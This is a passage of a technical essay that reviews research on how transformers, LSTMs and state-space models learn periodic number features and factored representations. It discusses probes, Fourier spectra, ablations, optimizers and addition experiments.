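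$$S_B=\frac1T\sum_r(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^\top,\qquad S_W=\frac1N\sum_r\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^\top.$$

The diagonal entries of $S_B$ add up to $\Phi_T/N$, where $\Phi_T$ is the total power at the frequencies $1/T,2/T,\dots,(T-1)/T$. The spikes therefore measure how far apart the class averages are but not how widely the numbers scatter around them, and a probe depends on both.

A small case built with the recipe from their proof shows the difference. Take the numbers 0 to 9 and give each a one-dimensional embedding,

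$$e(n)=10\,(n\bmod 2)+B\left\lfloor n/2\right\rfloor .$$

With $B=1$, the even numbers lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the odd ones at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, so a single cut at 7 separates them. With $B=11$, the even numbers lie at 0, 11, 22, 33 and 44 and the odd ones at 10, 21, 32, 43 and 54. Odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and no single cut classifies more than six of the ten correctly. Yet in both cases the averages of the two classes are 10 apart and the power at period 2 is 250. Even with $B=11$, that is three times the power at the neighbouring frequency, so the spike is still visible.

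Fu and colleagues give an example with 25 numbers and period 5, in which the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 36% while the power stays the same. The theorem shows that, for any period, some embeddings have arbitrarily high power even though no linear classifier does noticeably better than guessing on them.

The other half of the theorem, that no linear probe can beat chance without power at these frequencies, is slightly too strong as stated. If the even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and the odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a threshold at zero still classifies four of the six correctly. The result does hold for logistic regression, the probe that Fu and colleagues used, because its best fit gives the embedding zero weight when the class averages are equal.

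To see which case applies to the trained networks, they computed the best ratio of between-class to within-class spread along any direction $v$,

$$\max_v\frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v}.$$

At period 10, this ratio was 23.3 for the transformer and 0.29 for the LSTM, although the LSTM had ten times as much power (337 compared with 34). Unlike the ratio, power grows with the overall size of the embeddings, so the LSTM's higher power alone doesn't mean that it has a stronger pattern. The scatter within classes is also very uneven in the LSTM, where the largest spread was 8,569 times the smallest, compared with 122 times in the transformer. The LSTM's periodic signal seems to lie in directions where the scatter is large.

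### Changing the text

Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and the optimizer the same and changed what the network could learn about numbers. In one version, they replaced the numbers in each document with a run of numbers taken in order from elsewhere in the corpus. A price might then appear where the text called for a year, but sequences such as "3, 4, 5" survived. In another, they replaced each number with one drawn at random, weighted by how common each number is. Two further versions kept the original text but limited the network's context, one to short windows and the other to segments with only a few numbers.

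| Change | $T=2$ | $T=5$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 63.5 | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 94.1 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 89.6 | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| 1 number per segment | 85.9 | 34.3 | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 93.5 | 46.6 | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 88.7 | 34.9 | 51.7 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 71.7 | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 70.7 | 22.8 | 28.8 |
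| Numbers resampled by frequency | −5.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The spikes were nearly identical in all these models, even in the network trained on resampled numbers, where the only regularity left was how common each number is. That network is a better null baseline than the raw counts. A count is a single value per number, which limits any linear probe, but the network had the same 1,024 dimensions as the others and still scored at chance.

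The remainders must therefore come from the contexts in which numbers appear, and more than one kind of context contributes. Swapping the numbers breaks their link to the surrounding words, and kappa at period 10 falls to 28.8. The remaining signal probably comes from the order of the numbers. When each segment has only one number, the network can't relate numbers to each other, but kappa is still 45.0, so words alone are informative too.

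The size of each contribution is harder to estimate. Fu and colleagues separated the numbers by cutting the text halfway between them, which also shortened the context around each number. In a table full of figures, a segment might be only a few tokens long. Some of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0 may therefore come from short context, whose effect they tested separately with the windows.

When two of the models were fine-tuned on addition, the one trained on normal text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. This fits the idea that the remainders are useful, but the second model had also missed everything else that can be learned about numbers from text, such as their relative sizes.

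### Optimizers, and an LSTM with one change

An optimizer is the rule for changing the weights based on the measured errors. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a common optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, with Muon, which computes the update for a whole weight matrix at once. The table gives kappa at period 10. Mamba-2 is a later version of Mamba.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
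|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | 2.0 |

The transformer scores highest with Muon and Mamba-2 scores highest with AdamW, so the ranking of the architectures depends on the optimizer. In the Muon runs, the researchers still trained the embeddings with AdamW at the same learning rate, so Muon affected the embeddings only indirectly, by changing how the other layers learned.

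These comparisons don't control for the model's random seed. Each kappa is an average over 30 runs of the probe (three seeds with ten-fold cross-validation), apparently on a single trained network. A second Mamba-2 trained with AdamW might score 80 or 72, so the ranking of the first three architectures is uncertain. The gap between them and the LSTM is far too large for seed variation to explain.

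Two older methods scored in between. Word2vec, a shallow network that learns to predict nearby words, reached 29.3 on the same text, and a method that counts which words occur together reached 27.1. Both did better than the 12-layer LSTM, although neither has anything like a transformer's layers.

In April, Fu and colleagues attributed the LSTM's failure to its architecture, since a 4-layer version also failed. In a revised version of the paper, they gave the LSTM residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The new LSTM reached a kappa of 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. The period-10 result was still well below the transformer's, but no longer at chance. The unevenness of the LSTM's scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

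Both versions of the LSTM had the same memory and gates, so these can't explain why the first one stayed at chance. One possible explanation is that the first version's embeddings mostly learned how common each token is. All these models also use their embeddings to score the next token, and token frequency is the easiest thing to learn from that task. Without residual connections, information about context has to pass through twelve layers before it can influence the embeddings on the input side, and it may be too weak by then to have much effect. This would explain why the first LSTM's spectrum looks so much like that of the raw counts, but Fu and colleagues have not tested it.

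The LSTM also differed from the other three networks in several respects that have nothing to do with recurrence:

| | Transformer, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 | First LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the embeddings | 185 to 189 million | 101 million |
| Residual connections | Yes | No |
| Normalisation | Yes | No |
| Dropout | None | 0.1 |

Any of the remaining differences might account for the rest of the gap. An architecture combines many design choices, and comparing two networks tests all their differences at once. If the researchers had stopped at the first LSTM, a reader could have concluded that gated recurrence prevents a network from learning remainders. To find out which component matters, experimenters have to change the components separately, as Fu and colleagues did with one of them. Comparing how well each network predicts text would also help, since an LSTM that had learned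 little about language would probably fail on numbers too.

Given this result, the many SAE features that Pythia and Mamba share are no evidence about networks without residual streams, because both models have them.

### Addition with three digits and with nine

Such features can arise without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights on addition alone, using two seeds with each optimizer. In one task the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. In the other, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token.

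With nine digits, both optimizers led to the same spikes and to kappas of nearly 100 at periods 2, 5 and 10. With three digits, the spectrum depended on the optimizer and the seed, and kappa was near chance in all four runs.

The researchers explain the contrast by what each output token requires. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the network must produce 256 as the last token, because 456 and 800 make 1,256 and the thousand carries over. Every output token in the long sums is a remainder after division by 1,000:

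$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching groups of digits and $\gamma_i$ is the carry, 0 or 1. In the short sums nothing ever wraps around, so the task doesn't favour remainders over any other method.

The short task also has only about 500,000 different sums, and the networks saw each one roughly a thousand times, which makes memorising easier. A further experiment partly addresses the problem by comparing two tokenizers on sums with the same number of digits. On six-digit sums, a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three produced the spikes and the remainders, while one that treats most numbers as single tokens produced neither. However, each of the many single tokens must have appeared much less often.

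Results on the short task varied with the random seed. Of the two networks trained with AdamW, one memorised the sums and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, suddenly began to solve new ones, while the other never did. With only one seed, the researchers would have reported either success or failure for AdamW. But two runs can't show how often each outcome occurs, and the agreement on nine digits also rests on very few networks.

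The network that learned to add had kappas of 4, −14 and −5 at periods 2, 5 and 10, so a linear probe could not read remainders from its embeddings. Embeddings that encode remainders linearly are evidently one way to support addition, but addition does not require them.

The results also depend on the number base. Networks that learned to add in base 10 encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 encoded remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers without a common factor, so a network can split the problem into two smaller ones, which it can't do with 16. The base-16 result is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the nine-digit result. If producing remainders after division by 1,000 pushes the embeddings toward every period that divides 1,000, then working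 in base 16 should push them toward periods 2, 4 and 8. Even in the nine-digit networks, kappa at period 8 was below 8, although 8 divides 1,000.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested this with causal interventions on Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism, with the same neurons, as it does for plain numbers. In that model, periodic features do take part in the computation. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), extra training made the last digit of a sum easy to read from a model's activations, but the model did not learn a procedure for adding beyond its training range.

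### A process whose structure is known

With natural text, nobody knows which representation a network ought to learn. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating their own training data from five small random processes run side by side. At each step, every process emitted one of three or four symbols, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The network received only the tokens, with no indication that each had five parts.

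To predict the next token as well as possible, a network must keep track of what the earlier tokens imply about the hidden state of each process. It can represent the processes jointly or separately. Suppose there were only two processes with two states each. A joint representation would store the probabilities of all four combinations, which takes three numbers because the probabilities add up to 1. If the processes are independent, two numbers are enough, one for each process. For example, if the first is in state 1 with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.4, the probability that both are in state 1 is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the other combinations can be calculated in the same way.

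For the five processes in the experiment, the joint representation varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions and the factored one in $5\times2=10$. Shai and colleagues could calculate both numbers in advance, so they could check each network against them without matching features between networks.

The transformer learned the factored version. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, close to the 10 expected for the factored version and far from the 135 needed for the joint one. Linear regression recovered the state of all five processes. The directions for different processes overlapped heavily in untrained networks but became nearly perpendicular with training. The structure was already present in the token embeddings, as it was for numbers in Fu and colleagues' models. A transformer with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint version, gave similar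 results.

They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the processes depend on each other from the observer's point of view, so the factored representation loses information. At every noise level, the transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions and the transformers' predictions improved. The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring.

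Recurrent networks only partly matched the prediction. Shai and colleagues trained LSTMs and simple recurrent networks (RNNs), which have a state but no gates, on the five independent processes. Regression recovered all five in every network. An RNN with 32 dimensions needed about 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, as predicted, but one with 64 needed about 16. An LSTM with 32 dimensions behaved much like the larger RNN.

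A network with 32 or 64 dimensions has no room for the joint representation, so its low count is weak evidence that it tends to learn the factored one. An RNN with 256 dimensions gives better evidence, because it had room for the joint representation but came much closer to the factored one. The published LSTM result is for 32 dimensions, so it doesn't show whether LSTMs tend to learn factored representations or only lack room for anything else. Doubling the RNN's width also changed the result about as much as replacing it with an LSTM, so anyone comparing the two at a single width would have attributed the whole difference to architecture.
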